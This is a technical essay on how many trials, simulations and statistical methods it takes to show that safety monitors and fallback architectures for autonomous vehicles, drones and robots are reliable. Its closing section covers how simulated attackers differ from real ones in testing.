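In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to road deaths. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that their rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years at an average of 25 miles an hour. A fleet that is safer than human drivers will still have some deaths, so showing that it is safer takes far more driving. If its true rate were 20% lower than the human rate, the same 100 cars would have to drive about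 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot show that a car is safe just by test driving it before release, but this depends on how rare the measured outcome is. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that the car's injury rate is no higher than the human rate. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a car could avoid most minor collisions and still be bad at avoiding fatal ones.

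### Why most trials show even less

The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the machine will meet. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress that test cases must be statistically representative of use. They add that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert the reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another.

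Testbed teams seldom sample this way. The F-16 team chose its manoeuvres, and many of them were hard. Hard tests can make an architecture look less reliable than it would be in ordinary flight, but they leave out dangers nobody thought of. The 19% limit therefore applies at best to manoeuvres like the ones flown. To get a limit for a drone's delivery flights, a team would have to draw the routes, loads, weather and times of day at random from those the operator expects.

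Trials also use the same vehicle and the same room. Suppose some rovers of a certain design have a loose connector that makes the fallback fail. A team that runs 30 trials on one good rover has checked only one rover for this fault. With $n=1$, the formula gives a limit of 95%, so nearly the whole production run could have the fault. Ten trials on each of three rovers would lower the limit to 63%, and one trial on each of 30 rovers would lower it to 9.5%. The same applies to anything else that stays fixed during the trials, such as the floor, the lighting or the person who calibrated the sensors.

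Successive runs can depend on each other too, for example when a battery weakens or a sensor drifts. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that a run fails if the previous one failed. Testers then have to justify a belief about how strongly the runs depend on each other, rather than tacitly assuming independence by using the simple formula.

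Software changes between trials also complicate the count. If a rover fails on its tenth run, the team will usually fix the fault and carry on. The strict practice is to start counting again from zero, because the nine earlier successes came from different software and the fix may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain high confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

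Engineers have tried to avoid starting again by using reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the times between successive failures as a team removes faults. These models work for modest targets, but testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

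### How much a monitor helps, and where the gain stops

A safety architecture seems to avoid the need for this many trials, because harm occurs only if the controller errs and the protection also fails. If the controller makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours and the protection independently fails on one error in 1,000, harm occurs once in 100,000 hours. That failure rate has to include every way the protection can fail, such as a late switch or a fallback that cannot recover. In the simulated flights of Desai and colleagues, the rate would have been about one in four.

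To demonstrate a rate of one harmful event in 100,000 hours directly, a team would need about 300,000 hours without harm. To demonstrate the monitor's miss rate instead, it would need about 3,000 errors caught in a row. Waiting for the controller to make those errors by itself would again take 300,000 hours, so testing the monitor separately saves time only if the team provokes errors. At one a minute, 3,000 errors take 50 hours.

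But this works only if the provoked errors are like the real ones. Suppose that 5% of the controller's errors come from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor. Let $\lambda$ be the controller's error rate, $s$ the share of errors with such a shared cause, and $m$ the monitor's miss rate for all other errors. The rate of harm is then

$$\lambda\,[\,s+(1-s)\,m\,]$$

With $\lambda$ at one per 100 hours, $s$ at 5% and $m$ at one in 1,000, harm occurs about once in 1,960 hours, compared with once in 100,000 if no errors had a shared cause. A monitor that caught all the other errors would lengthen the interval only to 2,000 hours. Even if just one error in 1,000 had a shared cause, the interval would fall from 100,000 hours to about 50,000. Past a certain point, giving the monitor its own sensor therefore does more for safety than improving its software.

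A team could easily overlook the shared fault. If the team injected 3,000 false commands at the controller's output while every sensor was working, the monitor might catch them all. Corrupting the sensor that both parts use would expose the fault immediately, but would not show how often the sensor fails in service. To learn that, the team has to observe errors that arise naturally. If the shared fault makes the monitor miss 5% of them, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one missed error, and collecting 59 takes about 5,900 hours. Showing that the share is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 natural errors, or 300,000 hours. The team therefore loses the time it saved by provoking errors, unless it has another reason to believe that the two parts fail independently.

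### Do separately built parts fail independently?

Building two parts separately is not enough reason to assume that they will fail independently, as Knight and Leveson (1986) found in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote, on the assumption that versions written by different people would seldom fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

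The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. About half of the faults occurred in more than one version. For instance, some students checked whether three points lie on a straight line but overlooked one of the possible arrangements. Versions from the two universities also failed on the same inputs.

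Knight and Leveson used student programmers and a small program. They report, however, that the version by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others, and they argue that in practice engineers would duplicate only small, critical functions. Some proponents of multi-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. In the original paper, they reject the assumption that versions fail independently only for the application they tested. They warn that a voting system may be less reliable than theory predicts, but do not say that such systems are useless.

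In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write software. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, which appeared in all three programming languages. Changing the language or the agent therefore did little to remove shared faults. If an engineering team asks coding agents to write both a controller and its monitor, some mistakes are likely to appear in both.

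Ron and colleagues also found that voting reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Most of the single programs never failed. At the 95th percentile, the number of failures fell only from 429 to 419, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

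Littlewood and Strigini explain that systems developed by people who never spoke to each other can fail on the same inputs, even without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of driving situations are hard, and that a controller and a monitor each fail in 10% of the hard situations and never in the easy ones. Each then fails in one situation in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together in one situation in a million. They actually fail together in one in 10,000, even if their failures within the hard situations are unrelated. For a vehicle, low sun or heavy spray could be a hard situation for every optical sensor on board. A monitor has a simpler job than the controller and can use a different kind of sensor, which should reduce the overlap, but the size of the reduction has to be measured.

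### Can testing ever show extreme reliability?

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that this measurement is impossible for the most demanding applications. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a team that tested them for 100 years would have a better than 90% chance of seeing no joint failures. The team might then conclude that the programs fail independently and overstate the system's reliability a thousandfold. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can never confirm independence in extremely reliable systems, although they can refute it in fairly unreliable ones.

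Testers can't avoid the problem by treating the whole system as a black box and waiting for it to fail, either. A system that may fail in only one of a billion 10-hour flights has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli also tried a reliability growth model on real data. For one program, the model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

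Littlewood and Strigini show why regulators set such strict targets. If a system has one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and that system is one of many on board.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion to Butler and Finelli by another route. They use Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For someone who starts with no information, the probability that a system will run for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

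$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. The observer needs to see 19,000 failure-free hours to be 95% sure that the system will survive the next 1,000. One can dispute how they represent ignorance, but as they point out, no choice of formula would close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the testing done and the reliability claimed.

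Littlewood and Strigini suggest instead designing the wider system so that no piece of software has to be extremely reliable. They cite British guidance for nuclear power, which did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also had to rely on separate safety mechanisms. Testing could demonstrate that level of reliability for a monitor if it caught about 30,000 provoked errors in a row and those errors were representative.

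Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore adds that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. These claims are compatible with the 1993 arguments, which concern extreme reliability targets, whereas a small delivery rover moving at walking pace may need to meet only a modest one.

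### Credit for evidence from before the trials

Engineers usually have some evidence about a monitor before trials begin, such as a proof that its logic is correct or years of experience with similar monitors. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) take such evidence into account with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Their method needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its engineering goal, and a lower limit on the failure rate that is physically achievable. Of all the prior distributions consistent with both, it uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

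Let $\epsilon$ be the engineering goal, $\theta$ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and $p$ the less strict failure rate that the team wants to claim. After $n$ trials without failure, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than $p$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

This worst case assumes that a system that meets the goal barely meets it, and that a system that misses the goal is barely worse than the claim. That makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart through trials.

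For the monitor, suppose the claim is that it misses at most one error in 1,000, and the engineering goal was one in 10,000. To reach 95% confidence, it must catch the following number of errors in a row:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Errors caught in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 94% | 210 |

Strong prior evidence can remove the need for most of the trials, but a team that starts with only 50% confidence needs slightly more than the 3,000 given by the simple formula. The number of trials is very sensitive to this starting confidence. Raising it from 80% to 90% halves the number needed, and few engineers could justify choosing one figure over the other.

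Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the share of similarly verified systems that later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini show that, if we start from ignorance and see $k$ successes in $k$ comparable projects, the probability that the next one succeeds is $(k+1)/(k+2)$. Eight successes would justify the 90%. But a monitor counts as a success only if it misses no more than one error in 10,000, and showing this takes about 30,000 demands for each of the eight monitors. The projects also have to be comparable, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

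A proof of the monitor's logic can also support the prior, but the prior must cover what the proof leaves out, such as a sensor fault that stops the monitor from detecting hazards. An earlier paper by the same team, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), acknowledges that the evidence must support very strong prior beliefs and that the method does not solve every problem of extreme reliability.

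The calculation also keeps some assumptions of the simple formula, including independent trials and a constant failure rate. Zhao and colleagues defend the constant rate as a first approximation because a safety subsystem that does not learn could keep the vehicle's overall failure rate low and steady through updates to the driving software. They concede that each update changes which errors the subsystem has to handle. For a major update or a new environment, they use a separate model with one failure rate before the change and another after it.

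The level of detail in the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the method to a monitor that either allows the controller's plan or intervenes. It shows that if the log records only that the monitor was wrong, and not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly, the resulting claims can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to use the data cautiously. In a hypothetical example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, missing two dangers and intervening needlessly twice. It is right 99.992% of the time, but if only 100 of those decisions involved a real danger, it missed 2% of the dangers.

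Labelling the interventions is difficult. A safe outcome after the vehicle brakes does not prove that braking was necessary. Testers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the vehicle had not braked, usually with a simulator, so the count is again subject to the reality gap.

No feasible number of trials can settle before release whether an architecture is safe, but developers can limit how much they rely on it at first. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer starts with a small deployment and expands it as failure-free operation accumulates. At each stage, the conservative calculation gives a lower bound on the chance of completing the next period without a failure. A record of 10,000 failure-free hours supports much more confidence in a fleet's next 1,000 hours than in its next million.

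## Can simulation make up for too few physical trials?

A team can run thousands of simulations for every physical trial, but it cannot count them as physical trials. A drone's 30 physical passes and 3,000 simulated ones are not equivalent to 3,030 physical passes, because a drone that passes a test in simulation may fail it in reality. Simulation can still help in three ways, each of which supports a different claim. Teams can pair simulated runs with physical ones to estimate average performance more precisely. They can measure how much simulated results differ from physical ones and widen the safety margin to match. They can also search simulated situations for failures too rare to appear in a few dozen physical trials.

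### Pairing real runs with simulated ones

Suppose a drone fails in 3 of 30 randomly chosen situations. The team simulates the same 30, and the simulated drone fails in 6. In another 3,000 simulated situations, drawn at random from the same source, it fails 24% of the time. The simulator looks too pessimistic. But its failure rate was 20% in the original 30 situations and 24% in the larger sample, which suggests that the 30 were slightly easier than usual. A method called prediction-powered inference corrects for both:

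$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-G_i)+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j$$

$Y_i$ is 1 if the real drone failed in situation $i$ and 0 if it passed, $G_i$ is the simulated result for the same situation, and the $G'_j$ are the additional simulated results. Here the estimate is (10% − 20%) + 24% = 14%. Even a badly biased simulator does not bias the estimate, because on average the first term removes the bias the second adds.

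The older method of control variates multiplies every simulated result by a constant, which the team chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible. With the best constant, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated results for the same situation. When simulated runs are plentiful, $k/(k+n)$ is close to 1, so pairing multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.7 this factor is 0.51, and 30 real runs count as 30/0.51, or about 59.

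| Correlation $\rho$ | 30 real runs count as |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 59 |
| 0.9 | 158 |

Prediction-powered inference, as written above, fixes the constant at 1. If the real and simulated results have equal variance, this version gives a more precise estimate than real runs alone only when the correlation between those results exceeds 0.5.

In the 120 comparisons with the LeoRover, which steered around a taped track, the correlation between simulated and real verdicts comes to 0.53. With the best constant, 30 real runs would count as about 42. This may be optimistic for ordinary driving, because half of the noise patterns had already made the simulated rover fail.

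If the drone never fails in simulation, every $G$ is zero and the formula reduces to the failure rate in the real runs, so adding simulated runs doesn't help. A simulator that misses most failures helps only a little. For example, if the real drone fails 1% of the time and the simulator reproduces one in five of those failures without false alarms, $\rho^2$ is about 0.2, and pairing can save at most a fifth of the real runs.

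Pairing pass/fail results doesn't help either if the real machine never fails, as in most published physical trials of safety architectures. After 30 passes, the failure rate could still be nearly 10%, with or without the simulated runs. The team could pair a graded measurement instead, such as the distance left at the fence, but the average distance is little help in predicting the rare run that crosses it.

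#### What teams have gained from pairing

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied control variates to a self-driving car. The team had 138 real drives through intersections, a simulated version of each, and 781 further simulated drives. They would have needed 807 real drives to estimate the average closest distance to another vehicle with the same precision without simulation. The correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.995, far above what most testbed teams can expect. The simulator rebuilt each scene from recordings of the real drive, and the same driving software controlled the car in both.

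Luo and colleagues also measured how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands, using 200 pairs and 400 further simulated runs. The correlation was only 0.07, and pairing reduced the variance by less than 1%. When they used some of the pairs to learn a correction to the simulator's results, the variance fell by about 6%. They write that matching this without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but about 6% more would be enough. The 38% seems to come from comparing 200 real runs with the 145 pairs that their formula requires, which leaves out the 50 pairs used to learn the correction.

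*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. The team tested one controller on 60 objects both physically and in simulation, and on up to 700 more in simulation only. Simulated and physical results had a correlation of 0.72, and simulation saved more than 25% of the physical trials. The variance formula would predict a saving of nearly half. Part of the shortfall probably comes from using confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials. The team warns that control-variate intervals, which rely on a variance estimated from few runs, may contain the true value less often than they should. In a test that used one simulator in place of physical trials, adding simulated runs could make these intervals miss the true value even more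 often.

For a second controller, the correlation depended heavily on the mix of situations. With objects in four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and pairing saved more than 20% of the trials. The fourth position was harder than the others both in simulation and in reality. Without it, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and pairing saved no trials. A testbed team could likewise get a high correlation by mixing obviously easy situations with obviously hard ones, even if its simulator could not predict which borderline situations end in a crash.

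Pairing also requires choosing at random which situations to try on the real machine, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) does in its protocol for testing robot arms. The seven pedestrian encounters that Fremont and colleagues tested on the track would not meet this requirement, because the team chose them based on their simulated results. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real data often overrepresent interesting or dangerous situations. They also point out that their method estimates averages, which can hide poor performance in particular conditions.

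### Measuring the gap and widening the margin

A safety margin has to cover the difference between predicted and actual motion. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured this difference on a four-legged robot and on the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. They modeled both kinds of robot as a simple vehicle that drives forward and turns. They repeatedly sent a robot to a random place, gave it a random command, and compared its state one model time step later with the model's prediction.

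For the wheeled robots, the team used the largest of 600 such discrepancies as the bound. This bound covers at least 99.5% of all discrepancies with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for trials without a failure, but with measurements in place of trials. A robot can provide hundreds of these measurements without approaching an obstacle. For the four-legged robot, the team took 100 measurements, so the figure is 97%.

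Next, the team added a random disturbance, no larger than the bound, to every step of the simulation. For each robot, it tried controllers until one succeeded in at least 99% of simulated scenarios, again with 95% confidence. On the real machines, the wheeled robots completed all 40 randomised runs among fixed and moving obstacles, and the four-legged robot completed all 10 of its runs. These results fit the prediction but are weak evidence for it, since 40 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%, and 10 passes with a rate of up to 26%.

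The guarantee assumes that the measurements are independent and that future places and commands come from the same distribution. It also covers only a single step, not a whole run. Each step of the wheeled robots lasts 0.033 seconds, so a bound that holds for 99.5% of steps could fail about once every 7 seconds, though a single failure need not cause a collision.

Random disturbances also understate the effect of a model error that is always in the same direction. If the error is at most 1 cm per step and its direction varies randomly, 100 steps typically add up to about 6 cm, whereas a constant error of 1 cm per step adds up to a metre. A drone whose brakes are weaker than its model assumes has this constant type of error.

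#### Bounding whole paths

Measuring whole paths avoids both problems. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) records the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths in each of 100 planning problems. It then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. For a geofence, a team could make 100 stops with the real drone, at the speeds and in the winds it will meet in service, and record how far past its predicted stopping point the drone ended each time. The team would use the 91st smallest overshoot as the extra margin. The next stop under the same conditions would then have at least a 90% chance of ending inside the fence.

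A 99% guarantee would have to use the largest of the 100 overshoots, and a 99.9% guarantee would need at least 999 stops. Bounding the gap this way therefore has the same limit as counting failures.

Natraj and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone whose planner used an imperfect learned model. Without the extra margin, about 55% of its plans succeeded. With a margin set for 90% success, all of its plans succeeded on the same problems. But a wider margin leaves less free space, so the planner finds a route less often. The guarantee is also an average over problems. If a fifth of the problems were in narrow spaces, a drone could fail half of those and still meet a 90% target by always succeeding in open spaces.

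The guarantee covers the real machine only if the measurements come from that machine. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, designed a monitor that warns a test pilot a quarter of a second before sideways acceleration becomes excessive. They calibrated it on 50 unsafe simulated flights with randomly varied aircraft properties. The limit on missed warnings holds if the real aircraft is, in effect, another random draw from the same range. An aircraft with a control delay that the simulator leaves out would not meet that condition. The study includes no real flights.

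Outside a laboratory, the actual motion is uncertain. *Robustness without Wrinkles* (2026), a paper on robots that handle deformable objects, compares the predicted next observation with the robot's perception output and adds a separate allowance for camera error.

When simulated and real results differ widely, the safety margin needed to cover the difference may be too wide to be practical, and improving the simulator first is often better. *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026) compared 50 simulated and 50 real flights of a drone that squeezes through narrow gaps. The simulation understated the typical maximum tilt by 42%. The real drone was 20% heavier than the simulated one, and its motors responded about 14 milliseconds late. Putting the measured mass, inertia and motor response into the simulator reduced the difference in tilt to 4%. The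 42% and 4% figures compare medians, but a safety margin depends on the worst flights.

A better simulator can also reduce the real testing that certification requires. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) shows that a larger gap between simulation and reality, or a smaller margin in simulation, raises the upper bound on how much data its safety test needs. Its experiments used a second simulator in place of the real world.

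### Searching for rare failures

Running random simulations is a slow way to find a rare failure. In adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to autonomous vehicles in 2018, a learning algorithm controls conditions such as when a pedestrian steps into the road or how much noise a sensor has. The algorithm is rewarded when the vehicle fails and penalized for unlikely events, so it tends to find the more probable ways of failing. To test a safety architecture, testers could reward only collisions in which the monitor intervened late or not at all. Engineers could then replay the resulting sequence of events, fix the fault and try the sequence again on a testbed.

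The search can find only failures that the simulator can represent. If the simulated world pauses while the monitor computes, the search cannot reveal a late switch. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which maps the conditions in which robot arms fail to pick up and place objects, cautions that its boundaries hold for the simulator and need checking on real hardware. It cites earlier work suggesting that the conditions that cause failures usually carry over to hardware, even when the exact thresholds do not.

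#### From finding failures to estimating their rate

A search that produces 50 crashes does not show whether to expect a crash every week or every century. Importance sampling can produce such an estimate. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 10% of those drives and in no others. Random simulation would yield one crash per 100,000 drives. Testers can instead make the dangerous cut-in happen on half of all drives, and in 1,000 drives they will see about 50 crashes. They then weight each crash by the ratio of the natural frequency to the artificial one:

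$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[\text{crash in }x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of situation $x_i$ in natural traffic, and $q$ is its probability in the test. Each crash has a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000, so the estimate is 50/1,000 × 1/5,000, which is the correct rate of one crash in 100,000 drives.

The 50 crashes come from simulation, but the figure of one in 10,000 has to come from observing real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins actually happen on one drive in 1,000, the same 50 crashes imply a crash rate ten times as high. For a monitor, the equivalent figure is how often each sensor fault occurs in service, which fault injection cannot provide. The test must also include every kind of situation that can lead to a crash, because the estimate leaves out crashes from any situation where $q$ is zero.

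#### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues made importance sampling work for long drives among many cars. Every manoeuvre by a surrounding car affects the weight given to a drive, and altering many manoeuvres makes the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes useless. Their method therefore leaves nearly all the traffic behaving naturally and uses a neural network to decide when one car should do something dangerous.

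Such a network is hard to train because almost nothing in ordinary traffic is relevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones. This discarded 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

The basic simulated test was a 400 m drive on a two-lane highway. In natural traffic, a crash happened about once in 6 million drives, and estimating this rate to within 30% would have taken 190 million drives. In the trained traffic, a crash happened about once in 310 drives. After weighting, about 91,000 of these drives estimated the natural crash rate with the same precision, a speed-up of about 2,100 times.

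The team then tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, among virtual cars on two test tracks. The estimated crash rate reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. By the team's calculation, natural traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests respectively, more than 100,000 times as many.

These speed-ups are real, but they apply to a narrower question than how often the car would crash on public roads. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the crash rate in their simulation of natural traffic. That simulation, built from recorded driving, varies the surrounding cars and the road layout but not, for example, the weather. The track tests did not provide an independent check on the crash rate, because the other cars were virtual there too. A weighted estimate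 from 156 tests can also look stable only because no uncommon crash with a large weight has occurred yet.

Later work has concentrated on making the simulated traffic more realistic. Sun, Yan and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2023 study, released *TeraSim* (2025), an open-source simulator that adds jaywalking pedestrians, swerving cyclists and construction zones. It adjusts how often dangerous events occur so that the overall accident rate matches real statistics.

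A simulation can match overall crash statistics and still get the frequencies of particular events wrong, because many combinations of events give the same total. Human crash records also contain little information about situations that people handle easily but an automated car may not, such as a plastic bag blowing across the road. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) still lists biases in behaviour, motion and the distribution of scenes among the limitations of existing simulations of dangerous traffic.

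### Learned world models as simulators

Researchers can replace a programmed simulator with a learned world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what a machine's sensors will detect after each action. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), the controller chooses an action based on predicted camera images, and the model then predicts the images that would follow. Testers can restart a run instantly from any point, and a controller failure doesn't damage any equipment.

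Small prediction errors can build up over a run. The same study found inaccurate motion, drifting robot positions and accumulating visual faults in earlier models, while its own model's predictions stayed stable for longer. Sun and colleagues write that driving models show more unrealistic behaviour and violations of physics as a run gets longer, so they suit only short scenarios. A test can produce false confidence if an obstacle vanishes from the predicted images, or a false alarm if one appears that should not be there.

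Badithela and colleagues say there is growing evidence that simulators, including some video models, rank controllers in roughly the same order as real tests do. This ranking helps a team choose between controllers, but it does not show that the simulator predicts individual runs. Suppose two controllers fail 10% and 40% of the time on the real machine. A world model could reproduce both rates even if the simulated failures happened in entirely different situations from the real ones. Pairing simulated runs with real ones would then save no physical trials, and engineers who studied the simulated failures could fix the wrong faults. In 2025, Badithela and colleagues still listed run-by-run comparisons between world models and reality as future work.

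The partly learned simulator that Luo and colleagues used gave the strongest run-by-run match, with both measures of driving correlating above 0.9 with the real drives. But it reconstructs recorded drives instead of predicting new ones from scratch. A fallback that brakes hard or swerves takes the car off the recorded path, where the simulator has to fill in views that no camera recorded. The correlations come from ordinary driving through intersections and curves, so they are weak evidence about emergency manoeuvres.

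Researchers can also bound a world model's errors, much as Natraj and colleagues do for a conventional model. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) measures the largest error on each of a set of recorded trajectories and widens every predicted path into a tube that should contain the real one. The guarantee holds for a trajectory that resembles the recorded ones, not for all the plans a planner considers at once. A planner that compares hundreds of plans will tend to choose one whose danger the model underestimates, and such a plan is more likely than a typical one to leave its tube.

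## How do simulated adversaries differ from real ones?

A planner may exploit errors in its world model by accident, but an attacker looks for them on purpose and can exploit the most useful one repeatedly. Testers check whether a safety architecture withstands this by using a simulated adversary, which is a scripted, optimised or human stand-in for someone trying to make the system fail. The stand-in usually knows less than a determined attacker and has fewer options, so tests can understate the threat. They can also overstate it, because some attacks that work well in research papers do little to real vehicles.

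### Frequency and worst case

Let $p_i$ be how often situation $i$ occurs and $f_i$ the probability that the architecture fails in it. If chance alone decides which situations occur, the failure rate is the average $\sum_i p_i f_i$, and randomly chosen trials can estimate it. An attacker who can bring about any situation in a set $A$ will pick the one where failure is most likely. The failure rate is then

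$$\max_{i\in A} f_i$$

and the natural frequencies no longer matter.

Suppose an architecture copes with 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely combinations of sensor disturbances and always fails in the remaining one. A team that runs 3,000 random trials has a 74% chance of seeing no failure. If it sees none, it can correctly conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but an attacker who discovers the bad combination will succeed every time.

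Testers can try only some of the attacks in $A$, so the worst result they find is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. One successful attack proves that the machine is vulnerable, but a thousand failed attacks are weak evidence that it would withstand a different kind. The Department of Defense similarly says in its September 2025 guidebook that proving safety means proving that hazards do not exist, which is far harder than proving that they do.

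An upper bound on what an attacker can do has to come from the machine's design. Suppose a harbour boat compares its satellite position with an estimate from its own compass and speed log, and a monitor stops the boat if the two differ by more than 10 m. Engineers test the monitor by adding an error to the satellite position that grows by half a metre per second, and it trips after 20 seconds in every run. These runs test only whether the boat tolerates a drifting receiver, though the engineers might record them as a test of spoofing, in which someone transmits false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine. An attacker who knew the limit could keep the error at 9 m, and the monitor would never trip. If the boat's route passes 8 m from a shoal, a 9 m error is enough to put it aground.

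The engineers can fix this by moving the route another 10 m away from the shoal, plus the distance the boat needs to stop. Any error the attacker chooses is then either too small to cause harm or large enough to trip the monitor. This works only while the compass and log estimate stays accurate and the attacker can't tamper with it. Currents make the estimate drift, so the boat may have to correct it with satellite positions, and a slowly growing error in those positions could then make both wrong. A trial with a fixed drift rate might not reveal this.

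### Stand-ins for an attacker

The table lists the usual stand-ins in order of how freely they can act.

| Stand-in | What it can choose | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Injected sensor fault | Nothing, since testers set its size and timing | The architecture tolerates this fault |
| Fixed script | Nothing during the run, but its author can combine several steps | The architecture withstands this sequence |
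| Optimised attack | Any action the search allows, adjusted to earlier results | This search found no failure within its budget |
| Human told to break the limits | Improvised actions, through the controls provided | A motivated person could not break the limits this way in the time allowed |
| Independent red team | Its own target, method and moment, within agreed rules | Skilled outsiders found no way in with the access and time they had |

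A stand-in with less freedom can still be better at some tasks. A search can test thousands of small changes to an image that no person would think of, but it cannot switch to attacking the radio link. The pilots who tried to breach the F-16's limits could improvise, but only by flying the jet, so they could not falsify the position data the monitor relied on.

Fixed scripts are easy to repeat, so engineers can use them to check that a software update has not reopened an old weakness. They reveal little about new weaknesses, especially if the designer of the defence also writes the script, as was probably the case with Oktenli's simulated attacks. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) warn in *AI Sandboxes*, a framework for judging evidence from bounded test environments, that readers may not notice a weak attacker if the attack script is omitted. Without the script, outsiders who read that a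 boat "resisted spoofing" cannot tell whether the tester adapted the false position to the monitor or just let it drift.

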